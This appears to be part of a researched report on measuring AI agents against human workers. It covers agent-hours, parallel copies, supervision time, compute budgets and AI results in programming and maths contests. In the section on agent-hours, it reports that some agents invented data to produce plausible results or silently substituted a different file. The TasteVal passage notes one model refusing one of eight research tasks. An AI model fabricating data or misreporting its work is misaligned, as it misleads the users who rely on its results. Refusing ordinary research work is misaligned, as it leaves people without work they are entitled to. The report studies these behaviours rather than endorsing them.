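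Changes can conflict even when they are in different files. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a shop's program that should apply a discount once but doesn't apply it at all. One agent adds the discount to the pricing code and another adds it to the checkout code. Either change alone fixes the fault, but together they apply the discount twice.

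Suppose a correct discount is worth two points and a third agent's repair of the receipts is worth one. Tested separately, the three changes gain 2, 2 and 1 points. Accepting all three gains only one point, because the discount is still wrong. Accepting just the pricing and receipt changes gains three, the maximum.

Li and colleagues propose testing each change separately and sorting the changes into groups whose members can't affect the same check. Within a group the gains add up exactly, so the user can accept the whole group with the largest total. If two groups are enough, the better one provides at least half the sum of the separate gains. In the shop example, the pricing and receipt changes form one group and the checkout change forms the other, and accepting the first group keeps three of the five points. The method requires knowing which parts of the program can affect which checks,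 and the guarantee no longer holds if the user overlooks a connection.

The test used small programs with three modules. In 11 of 28 cases, agents proposed changes that worked separately but not together. Accepting every change solved none of the 11, while the verified method solved all of them. However, the conflicts came from dividing work that one agent could easily do. A single agent working on the whole program also solved all 28 cases, usually in one attempt. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the single agent took about a third of the time and had a quarter of the input cost.

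Larger programs gave parallel agents more to do. In the next table, each module has five faults, and the agents' changes never conflicted. The times are estimated from the durations of the agents' calls, assuming that parallel agents start together.

| Modules | One agent | Parallel agents | Speed-up | Speed-up if each round of checks takes 5 minutes | Input cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
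| 4 | 2.4 min | 3.5 min | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 4.2 min | 2.9 min | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 times |
| 16 | 9.2 min | 4.5 min | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| 32 | 15.3 min | 4.1 min | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 times |

With 32 modules, the parallel agents finished almost four times as fast at twice the input cost. Most of that speed advantage disappeared if each round of checks took five minutes, because the work could not finish until the checks did. The same problem arises when a team divides the engineer's program. Its members can rewrite functions separately, but someone still has to test the combined program, and a long test delays the result however quickly the agents write.

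Testing changes carefully also doesn't ensure that a team finishes. On 16 harder repair tasks, each attempted three times with an older Qwen model, the verified method reduced the average number of failed checks from 34 to 6, while accepting every change left an average of 20. Neither method fully repaired any program within three rounds.

### Four robot agents and one

An October 2026 robotics experiment shows that elapsed time, agent-hours and the amount of work can each give a different impression of the same team. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to control robots. The agents practised in *exploration episodes*, or trial attempts at the task, and improved their programs between them. On a simulated toast-making task, the researchers compared one agent with teams whose members shared a workspace but each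 had their own simulated robot. The final programs then ran on 32 new scenes without the agents' help.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model. The agent-hours are the elapsed times multiplied by the number of agents.

| Agents | Episodes allowed | Elapsed hours | Agent-hours | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
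| One Claude Code | 48 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 50.0% | 63.3 |
| Four Claude Code | 32 | 4.9 | 19.6 | 87.5% | 92.2 |
| One Codex | 32 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 40.6% | 66.4 |
| Two Codex | 32 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 56.3% | 65.6 |

The four Claude Code agents produced a better program than the single agent and finished 2.8 times as fast, in 4.9 hours rather than 13.7. But they used 43% more agent-hours in total. A comparison at equal agent-hours would give the single agent another 5.9 hours, and nobody knows how good its program would then have been.

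The single agent was also allowed more practice, with 48 episodes to the team's 32. At the single agent's average pace, 32 episodes would have taken about 9.1 hours, which reduces the team's speed-up from 2.8 to about 1.9. The single agent used about 17 minutes per allowed episode, while the team used about 37 agent-minutes. These figures fit Huang and colleagues' description of parallel exploration as giving up some efficiency to save elapsed time.

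The Codex comparison is cleaner because both sides had 32 episodes. Two agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as one, used 30% more agent-hours and reached nearly the same score. The speed-ups at equal numbers of episodes correspond to a λ of about 0.63 for two Codex agents and about 0.45 for four Claude Code agents. Both values are within the range researchers have assumed, but they come from one task and don't account for differences in program quality.

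The Claude Code team's higher score is harder to interpret. The team had less practice than the single agent, so extra episodes can't explain its success. Sharing may have helped, or the team may have been lucky. Elsewhere in the same study, more practice sometimes led to a worse program. For example, the score for hanging up mugs fell from 36.9 with 16 episodes to 33.3 with 32. The team also had four simulated robots, and with real ones the user would need three more machines to save those hours.

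## Counting hours and compute on both sides

Agent-hours in the robotics comparison count all running time equally, but one agent may spend an hour writing code while another spends it waiting for a program to finish. Human hours vary too, because someone at work from nine to five may spend only part of the day on the task.

### Inside an agent-hour

At each step, an agent's model writes a command or a piece of code, the software around the model runs it, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how long the model and the software each took on four astronomy and genomics tasks that required an agent to find and operate a specialist scientific model. Running code and other tools took most of the time with all five language models, from 54% with Step-3.7-Flash to 73% with Claude Sonnet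 5.

The table extrapolates their median figures to one hour of running time. No run was allowed more than 20 minutes.

| Model | Writing speed (tokens per second) | Minutes writing | Minutes running tools | Steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-35B | 127 | 18 | 42 | 432 | 137,000 |
| Qwen-122B | 83 | 25 | 35 | 360 | 123,000 |
| Qwen-397B | 70 | 27 | 33 | 366 | 113,000 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 94 | 28 | 32 | 360 | 156,000 |
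| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 16 | 44 | 216 | 82,000 |

A model's writing speed therefore has a limited effect on how much an agent does in an hour. If Sonnet 5 wrote twice as fast, the same work would take about 52 minutes instead of 60. Even instant writing would make the agent only 1.4 times as fast, because tool use would still take 44 minutes. Amdahl's law applies here too, with tool use as the part that doesn't get faster.

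The speed of the machine can matter more. If each test of the engineer's program takes ten minutes, the agent and the engineer can each run at most 48 tests in eight hours. If the agent's computer runs the tests twice as fast, its limit rises to 96. An experimenter who matches the hours but not the machines gives one side more chances to learn from its results.

The number of agent-hours also depends on whether waiting counts. Suppose an agent starts a six-hour test and does nothing until it ends. Counting from the start of the run to its end gives six agent-hours, while counting only the model's own activity gives a few minutes. The longer count makes sense if the agent occupies a machine that others could use, and the shorter one if the buyer pays only for tokens. The two counts also differ when an agent stops to ask a question at 6 p.m. and nobody answers until 9 a.m. the next day. Those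 15 hours are part of elapsed time, but the agent did no work in them.

Agents can also start other agents, usually called *sub-agents*, to handle parts of a job. If a main agent waits for an hour while four sub-agents work, the total is one agent-hour if you count only the agent the user started, four if you count only working agents, and five if you count them all.

None of these counts measures the quality of the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 people with four agent systems on 16 tasks in data analysis, writing, design and similar skills. The agents needed 88% less time than the people, but their work was of lower quality. Some agents invented data to produce a plausible result, and some that couldn't read a file from the user looked for a different one. An agent that makes up a missing figure will finish sooner than a person who tracks it down, so part of the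 time saved may come from skipping work.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best-known count of agent-hours inside a company. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total human working time.

An agent-workday here is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. If the agents ran only during an eight-hour working day, an average of 3.1 would be running at any moment for each person at work. If they ran over a full 24 hours, the average would be just over one. The figure therefore fits equally well with a researcher who directs three agents during the working day and one who keeps a single agent running day and night.

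eWeek also reports that the total includes sub-agents. OpenAI states this explicitly only for a separate chart of how many agents researchers run at once. If sub-agents do count, a change in the software that splits the same job among more of them could raise the figure without any change in what the researchers get done.

An average can also hide large differences between people. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June, Codex users at the 99th percentile across the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to more than two and a half agents running around the clock.

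Converting 24.8 agent-hours into human work would require knowing what the agents did in that time. Those hours would replace about 212 person-hours at the speed found in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, but little more than one person-hour at the speed of the slowest setup in *ComponentBench*, where agents operated computer interfaces. Neither figure is an estimate for OpenAI's researchers, whose tasks differ from those in both papers, but the gap shows that running time alone is a poor measure of output.

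OpenAI doesn't present the figure as a measure of output. It calls its measurements preliminary and expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than they do. As agents take over some steps, researchers spend more of their effort on the steps that are hard to automate, and limited computing power may also slow research. The data cover most use of coding agents, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

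The agents also depended on the people in the comparison. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very few of the tokens the agents wrote went to high-level planning. The ratio therefore compares the working time of supervisors with the running time of the agents they supervise.

### Overnight work and unused work

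Agents can accumulate working hours overnight, while people sleep. Kwa (2026) explored this in a two-hour role-playing exercise at METR, in which three researchers planned two days of work as if they had AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. He judged that agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. The researchers would have to arrange their projects so that such tasks were ready by evening.

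Kwa also expects researchers to start long experiments before knowing whether they need them, and to have agents guess at results or feedback that hasn't arrived. This could save days of elapsed time, but the agent-hour total would include much work that nobody uses.

Running time can also understate the agents' contribution. Kwa sketched a future research project that takes about 42 days. Agents work for only about eight hours of it, not counting the time to run the evaluations. In three of those eight hours, an agent does setup work that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. The rest of the project goes to experiments, data collection and review. The exercise was a game and its numbers are guesses, but it illustrates how agents can do most of the coding and still contribute few hours.

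### Active human time

*Active human time* is the time a person spends working on the task itself. If an engineer writes a program between nine and five, with an hour for lunch and two hours of meetings, eight hours pass but only five are active human time.

Human time is harder to measure once agents do much of the work. METR estimated it from 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person typed in several sessions, so directing three agents at once didn't triple the person's hours.

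This method can undercount or overcount working time. Suppose someone types a message at 9:02 and another at 9:31, and reads the agent's code in between. The method counts 20 minutes, although the person worked for about half an hour. It would also count 20 minutes if the person spent the time between messages drinking coffee.

METR then had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and divided that estimate by the active time. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

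Even so, running more agents may not have made that person 13 times as productive. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit, because people use AI for optional jobs they would otherwise skip and choose tasks that suit it. The language model also tended to give longer estimates than people did. A high ratio also applies to only part of the day. Someone who codes with AI for four hours at four times the usual speed and has four hours of meetings gets 2.5 times as much done as before.

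METR's November pilot limited participants' active time. People with Claude Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6 after 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up in active time. The limit doesn't fix the number of agent-hours, because an agent that runs while its user is asleep adds nothing to the user's active time. One participant could use eight agent-hours and another eighty within the same limit. Limiting active time suits an employer who is short of skilled people but has plenty of computing power, though the 1.8-fold speed-up doesn't show how long the work takes from start to finish.

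It is also getting harder to recruit people to work without AI as a comparison. Becker and colleagues found that more and more developers declined to join their experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still take part may be the ones who gain least from AI, which would make it look less useful than it is.

### Supervision belongs to the AI side

Time spent helping an agent counts toward the AI side's total. Suppose one agent works on the trading program for eight hours, while an engineer spends half an hour writing instructions, an hour answering questions and an hour checking the result. The AI side has used eight agent-hours and 2.5 person-hours, so the engineer has saved 5.5 hours rather than eight.

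Running several copies can multiply the supervision time. If twenty copies each need an hour of answers, supervision takes 20 person-hours, two and a half times the eight hours the engineer would have had for the whole job. Reviewing the twenty programs takes additional time. A user can avoid most of the supervision by leaving the copies alone, but then no one will help the copies that get stuck.

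*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports that people who fitted AI tools into their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. Those who used AI to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and correcting its output. If human time were left out of the count, both uses would appear to save time.

### Groups that finish sooner but use more person-hours

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in 1952, when Donald Taylor and William Faust had students play Twenty Questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Fifteen students played alone, 30 played in pairs and 60 played in groups of four. The pairs and groups of four needed fewer questions, failed less often and finished sooner than individuals. But when Taylor and Faust multiplied the time by the number of players, individuals had used the fewest person-minutes per problem.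 Groups of four failed less often than pairs but were no faster, so they used about twice as many person-minutes.

A group of four has to finish four times as fast as one person to use the same number of person-hours. If one person solves a puzzle in eight minutes and a group of four solves it in five, the group uses 20 person-minutes instead of eight. Whether the group did better depends on whether anyone needed the answer sooner.

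Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon asked in 1955 how much of a group's success comes from working together. In their simplest model, a group solves a puzzle if at least one member would have solved it alone, so its chance of success follows the same best-of-k formula as separate AI runs. A group can therefore beat the average individual without its members helping each other.

Their other model divides the puzzle into stages and assumes that the group can move on as soon as one member solves the current stage. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and each person has a 50% chance of solving each one. One person working alone has a 25% chance of solving the puzzle. Four people working separately have a 68% chance that at least one of them solves it, and four who share each stage's solution have an 88% chance.

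If every attempt takes ten minutes, one person uses an average of 40 person-minutes for each puzzle solved. Four people working separately use 59, and four who share solutions use 46. Sharing removes most of the extra time in this example. The agents that shared findings on a forum benefited in a similar way.

### Equal inference compute

An experimenter comparing one long AI run with twenty short ones can hold inference compute equal instead of hours. This works only for comparing AI setups with each other, since the human engineer uses no inference compute.

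A common approximation is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per *active parameter* for each token it processes. The active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, which in many models are a small part of the total. Qwen-397B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, while Qwen-35B has 3 billion active parameters. At the rates in Wiedmann and colleagues' runs, an hour with the larger model produces fewer tokens but uses 4.7 times as much compute to write them. Two models can therefore use very different amounts of compute in the same number of agent-hours.

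Many experimenters limit tokens, which are easier to count, but they have to specify which tokens the limit covers. An agent's model receives the whole conversation again at each step, including earlier code and output, so it reads far more than it writes. Over the four tasks, Qwen-397B read about 1,139 million tokens and wrote 28 million, or 41 tokens of input for each token of output. With a budget of one million tokens, an agent can write a million tokens if only output counts, but about 24,000 at that ratio if input counts too.

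Much of the repeated input can be cheap because providers can store the results of processing a text and reuse them when the same text is sent again, which is called *prompt caching*. For Sonnet 5, Wiedmann and colleagues paid 59% to 66% less than the list price without caching. Two researchers could therefore correctly report costs for the same runs that differ by a factor of almost three, depending on whether they account for caching.

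Caching matters particularly for copies. If twenty agents each begin with the same 50,000 tokens of notes and code, they read a million tokens in total before writing anything. With caching, the provider may need to process the shared part only once. A limit on raw token counts would then penalise the copies for computation that didn't take place.

A token limit also leaves tool use unrestricted. An agent can write a 200-line program in a minute and let it search for better solutions all night, using hardly any tokens. Wiedmann and colleagues limited elapsed time for this reason, because a token limit would have restricted writing but not running code, which took longer. However, a time limit doesn't restrict how many copies write at once.

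### Equal experiment compute

Experiment compute is easier to match between a person and an AI because both can use the same machine. The number of copies then matters less than it seems. Twenty agents sharing one graphics processor for eight hours have 160 agent-hours but only eight processor-hours for testing, the same as an engineer using it for the same time. The agents can read code and plan in parallel, but they have to take turns running tests.

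*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, with equal compute for experiments on both sides. A "Researcher", either a person or a model, works on one of eight AI research tasks by describing experiments in general terms. A separate AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so coding skill is the same on both sides. Each attempt has one Nvidia H100 processor and ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

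Jaffe and Sherburn score each run by the compute it needed. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 processor-hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, they take the model's final score instead and find how much compute the expert needed to reach it. When a model is far from the expert's level, they first compare it with other models and then multiply the ratios.

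Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it needed about 17 processor-hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. It would have needed 35 at the bottom of the interval and nine at the top. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been behind the experts.

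Selection favoured the people in this comparison, because Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard but averaged the results of Opus 5.5 and the other models over six runs per task. They recruited 24 experts, with at least two and an average of about three on each task. If three equally skilled experts had normally distributed scores, their best would be 0.85 standard deviations above their average. Three experts could also use up to 120 processor-hours in total on a task, but the human standard counts as only 40.

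Other conditions may have favoured the models. Their own tokens didn't count, so they could think for as long as the time limit allowed. That limit was 120 hours, or five full days. A person who works eight hours a day is active for 40 of those hours, while a model can also work through the night. The experts also couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. On the other hand, they had spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field before they started.

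The rule also concerns serial compute. Each run had one processor and did one experiment at a time, so the Researcher could use every result in planning the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that a larger cluster wouldn't have the same effect, because it allows more experiments per round but doesn't add rounds of learning. A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching a given score in less than half the time on the same hardware, which doesn't imply that 17 processors for an hour would be as good as one processor for 17 hours.

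Equal processor-hours can involve different amounts of computation. Jaffe and Sherburn count any time in which the processor shows activity, so an hour at a tenth of its capacity counts the same as an hour at full capacity. This seems reasonable here because arranging experiments to make good use of the hardware is part of the skill they want to measure.

The choice of measure strongly affects how fast the models appear to improve. Since December 2025, the best multiplier has doubled about every three months. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of when the models reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Scores often rise slowly late in a run, so a model that does slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

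The two sides' costs also differed greatly, even though their experiment compute was equal. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that spending as much on the agent as on a human could improve its results considerably. But thirty full runs could use 1,200 processor-hours against the expert's 40, which would break the equal-compute rule that made the comparison fair. Matching total spending, as METR does for its expenditure horizon, means accepting unequal experiment compute whenever one side's labour is cheaper.

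### Equal computation with a human brain

The last possible meaning of equal compute includes an estimate of the computation done by the engineer's own brain. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the usual source. One of his methods starts from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which he puts at 10^14 to 10^15. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain's work corresponds to 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

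Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. At that rate, eight hours (28,800 seconds) of thinking takes 2.88 × 10^19 operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the same computation would be enough for about 144 million tokens.

The number of copies this allows depends on how the tokens are counted. Suppose the model writes 113,000 tokens an hour, like Qwen-397B in the table above, and takes in 41 tokens for each one it writes. Then 144 million tokens would keep about four copies running for eight hours if the model had to reprocess all its input at every step, or about 160 if caching meant that input tokens didn't count. The true figure lies between these, since the model has to process new input at least once.

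The uncertainty about the brain is much larger still.

| Operations per second | Tokens for eight hours | Copies, all input processed afresh | Copies, written tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.4 million | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 10^15 | 144 million | 4 | 160 |
| 10^17 | 14.4 billion | 380 | 16,000 |
| 10^21 | 144 trillion | 3.8 million | 160 million |

The first three rows cover the range from the synapse method. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21, the figure in the last row. At the low end, the engineer's eight hours would equal less compute than one full run if the model processed all its input afresh. At 10^17, they would equal hundreds or thousands of runs. An experimenter could therefore defend almost any number of copies as "equal compute" by choosing a suitable row.

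The whole brain may also not be the right thing to count, because much of the engineer's brain is busy with seeing, moving and keeping the body running. An experimenter who counted only the part that works on the program would allow fewer copies. Carlsmith's estimate concerns how much computation would be enough to match the brain with the right software, which may be far more efficient than today's models. If a model needs a hundred times as many operations as the brain for the same thought, equal computation would give it a hundredth of the thinking.

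## Timed contests: the same clock, unequal numbers of machines

In most public contests between people and AI, both sides get the same problems and the same deadline, but the AI's owner decides how much hardware to use. These contests follow the many-copies rule, and the number of copies is usually undisclosed.

### Chess and Go

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 under tournament time limits. Kasparov thought alone, while Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess. These examined different continuations for the same move, so Deep Blue was more like a team dividing up a task than a set of copies competing to give the best answer.

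AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, also spread its search over many machines. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared a single-machine version, which used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, with a distributed version that used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. The distributed version had more than twenty times the hardware and won 77% of the games between them.

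Better training later mattered more than the number of machines. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol, which used 48 of these chips.

### AI entries in 2025 and 2026

Recent contests have tested mathematics and programming. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams write programs that must pass every test. In the heuristic final of its World Tour, the Japanese contest site AtCoder sets a single optimisation problem with an open-ended score.

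| AI entry | Time limit | Result | Number of parallel attempts | How the answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, IMO 2025 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 of 42 points | Several, no number given | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 of 42 points | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| NVIDIA, IMO 2026 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 30 of 42 points | Up to 384 per problem in the first round | Highest average score from AI judges |
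| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | 5 hours | 12 of 12 problems | Two models, no number given | One of the two models chose |
| Google, ICPC 2025 | 5 hours | 10 of 12 problems | "Multiple" agents, no number given | Agents tested and revised their programs |
| OpenAI, AtCoder heuristic 2025 | 10 hours | Second place | Not disclosed | The last submission counted |
| OpenAI, AtCoder heuristic 2026 | Two days | First place | Not disclosed | The last submission counted |

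### The mathematical olympiad

In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's systems each scored high enough on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems for a gold medal, which only 67 of the 630 students won, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The IMO's judges certified Google's result. OpenAI had not entered, but tested its model on the problems and had former medallists grade the proofs. Google's system considered several solutions in parallel, according to heise's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*. OpenAI's Alexander Wei partly credited "test-time compute scaling", or using more computation to answer each problem, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

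*MathArena* (2025), an independent evaluation, found that publicly available models all scored below 40% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the two companies' systems. Stronger models, more attempts or better selection could each explain the difference, and the published results don't separate their effects.

In 2026, the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both reported perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NVIDIA's entry finished one point above the gold-medal cutoff, but its developers published a far more detailed account of how it worked.

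*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that began with 384 attempts at each problem. Three versions of one model each made 16 attempts under each of eight sets of instructions. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best and had each version revise each proof four times using the judges' criticisms, which produced up to 192 new attempts per round. At the end, all three versions scored up to three finalists 16 times each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

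The contest run used about 4,800 hours of graphics-processor time. Over the two sessions, which total nine hours, that averages about 530 processors running at once, while a student works alone for the same time.

The system found all four proofs that earned full marks within the first 76 minutes of a session. It got one point for each of the other two problems, and the rest of the allotted time didn't improve its score. Its own judges had put the total at about 32 points because they gave too much credit to its proofs for those two problems. A separate panel of AI judges from other companies made the same mistake.

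More attempts by the same version of the model didn't help much either. Moshkov and colleagues tested this on 30 other problems, where the top-ranked proofs could together earn up to 210 points.

| First-round attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted proof | Points for the top-ranked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 128 by one version | 13 | 135 |
| 256 by the same version | 14 | 139 |
| 128 by that version and 64 by another | 15 | 159 |

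The token counts in the last two rows are about the same because the second version wrote longer proofs. Changing the training of some copies therefore helped more than adding identical ones.

The strongest public models may no longer need many attempts at this contest. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 problems using different *harnesses*, the software that runs a model as an agent. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems using its provider's standard coding agent, so a more elaborate harness couldn't raise its score. GLM 5.2, a weaker model, rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 with the more elaborate harness, which moved it up a medal band.

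### Three students at one computer

An ICPC team has three students but only one computer. In five hours, the team can put in 15 person-hours of thinking but only five hours at the keyboard. If each program took 25 minutes to type and test, twelve programs would take up all five hours, however quickly the students thought. AI copies can each have their own computer.

The best human team in 2025 solved 11 problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model to write programs, and the experimental model selected which to submit, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and its ninth submission on the hardest problem was correct. The models could run code but had no internet access.

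Google's agents each proposed solutions, tested them and revised them based on all the attempts, as Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. The ICPC confirmed that the programs Google submitted were correct but did not validate the system that produced them.

The number of submissions is a poor guide to how many programs an entrant wrote. OpenAI made 20 submissions to solve 12 problems, but its models could have written three or three thousand programs for each submission. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology also made 20 submissions and solved nine problems, according to the scoreboard published by ICPC (2025).

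Copies can also improve an ICPC ranking without making repeated attempts at any problem. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by total time, which is the sum of the times at which they solved each one. Suppose every problem takes 30 minutes. One copy that works through ten problems in order finishes them after 30, 60, 90, and so on up to 300 minutes, for a total of 1,650 minutes. Ten copies that take one problem each all finish after 30 minutes, for a total of 300.

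Google's system solved eight problems within 45 minutes. Its total time for the ten problems it solved was 677 minutes, which would have put it second. A single worker would have had to average less than six minutes per problem to match its first eight. In a discussion started by jonathanirvings on the programming site Codeforces, one user guessed from the close timing of OpenAI's submissions that the company had cloned its whole system for each problem.

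An NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, while the best student scored 498.27. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that the system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. On the 2025 problems, where the gold threshold was 438.3, a smaller NVIDIA model scored 291 on its own. With extra computation, it scored 468 when a program had it repeatedly generate, test and refine a varied set of solutions.

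### AtCoder's open-ended problem

OpenAI's system led for most of the ten-hour AtCoder heuristic final in 2025 before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. A year later, nobody caught up with OpenAI's system, and Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

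The rules prevent entrants from submitting many programs and keeping the best score. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) required a five-minute wait between submissions, which allowed about 120 in ten hours. After the contest, AtCoder tested only each entrant's last submission on new inputs, so a lucky score during the contest didn't count. But an entrant with many AI copies could still write and test far more than 120 programs privately.

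The 2026 final ran over two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bars submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 but mentions no limit on computing. If an AI system is allowed to keep working during the break, each copy gains ten agent-hours while the human finalists sleep.

An OpenAI system also won AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, in which programs must give exact answers. It solved all five problems in seven hours, although one took about three hours and another took longer. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness to scale up computation (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026).

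Sakana AI reported that its agent used $1,300 of computing to take first place in an AtCoder heuristic contest with 804 human participants. This was an ordinary contest, not a World Tour final. The same money would pay for almost nine person-hours at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for skilled work on the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Whether many copies are fair

One view is that an AI system that follows the rules and meets the deadline has earned its rank. The rules don't guarantee equal amounts of thinking, and the ability to run many copies is a real advantage of software that benefits someone who needs a proof in four and a half hours.

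Others object that a single rank hides many attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated this in July 2025 by imagining different rules for students at the IMO. Six teammates could work on each problem together, and their leader could submit only the best solution or quietly withdraw if none was good enough. Under these rules, students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold.

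The contest results support the first view in one important respect. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's system had to choose its proofs without seeing the official marks, so its score doesn't depend on a perfect verifier. When its own judges overrated a flawed proof, the system submitted it, and a user would have received the same proof. The ICPC and AtCoder's algorithm final told entrants during the contest whether each submission was correct and let them try again, but the human entrants got the same feedback.

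Pooling the human entries wouldn't have changed the winner in the 2025 ICPC finals or AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final either. At the ICPC, no team solved the one problem that the best team missed, so all 139 teams together solved 11 problems, one fewer than OpenAI. At AtCoder, the best person scored 4,300 of 8,300 points. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points for each problem, and the three that people solved were worth 4,300 in total, so combining the answers of all 12 finalists would have added nothing. Finalists working together might have solved more, but OpenAI's lead doesn't come merely from comparing many AI attempts with one person's.

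Even so, AtCoder treats paying for extra attempts as a problem when people compete with each other. In August 2026, it banned most uses of generative AI in its short heuristic contests. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that expensive subscriptions could give some participants better models, longer reasoning and more trials. For long contests, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) keeps a ban on scripts that generate many AI solutions and select among them by score. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would equalise spending.

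These rules are compatible with an exhibition match that lets OpenAI use as many copies as it likes. An ordinary contest is meant to rank participants by skill, and unequal computing resources would distort the ranking. An exhibition can instead test whether any AI system can beat the best people by the deadline, but its result doesn't measure what one run of the model can do.

Tao's point about withdrawing also applies to companies that test their own AI systems. If a company announces only its successes, the public sees only the best results from an unknown number of tests. A company can avoid this by entering a contest in advance, as OpenAI did for AtCoder's 2026 exhibition match.

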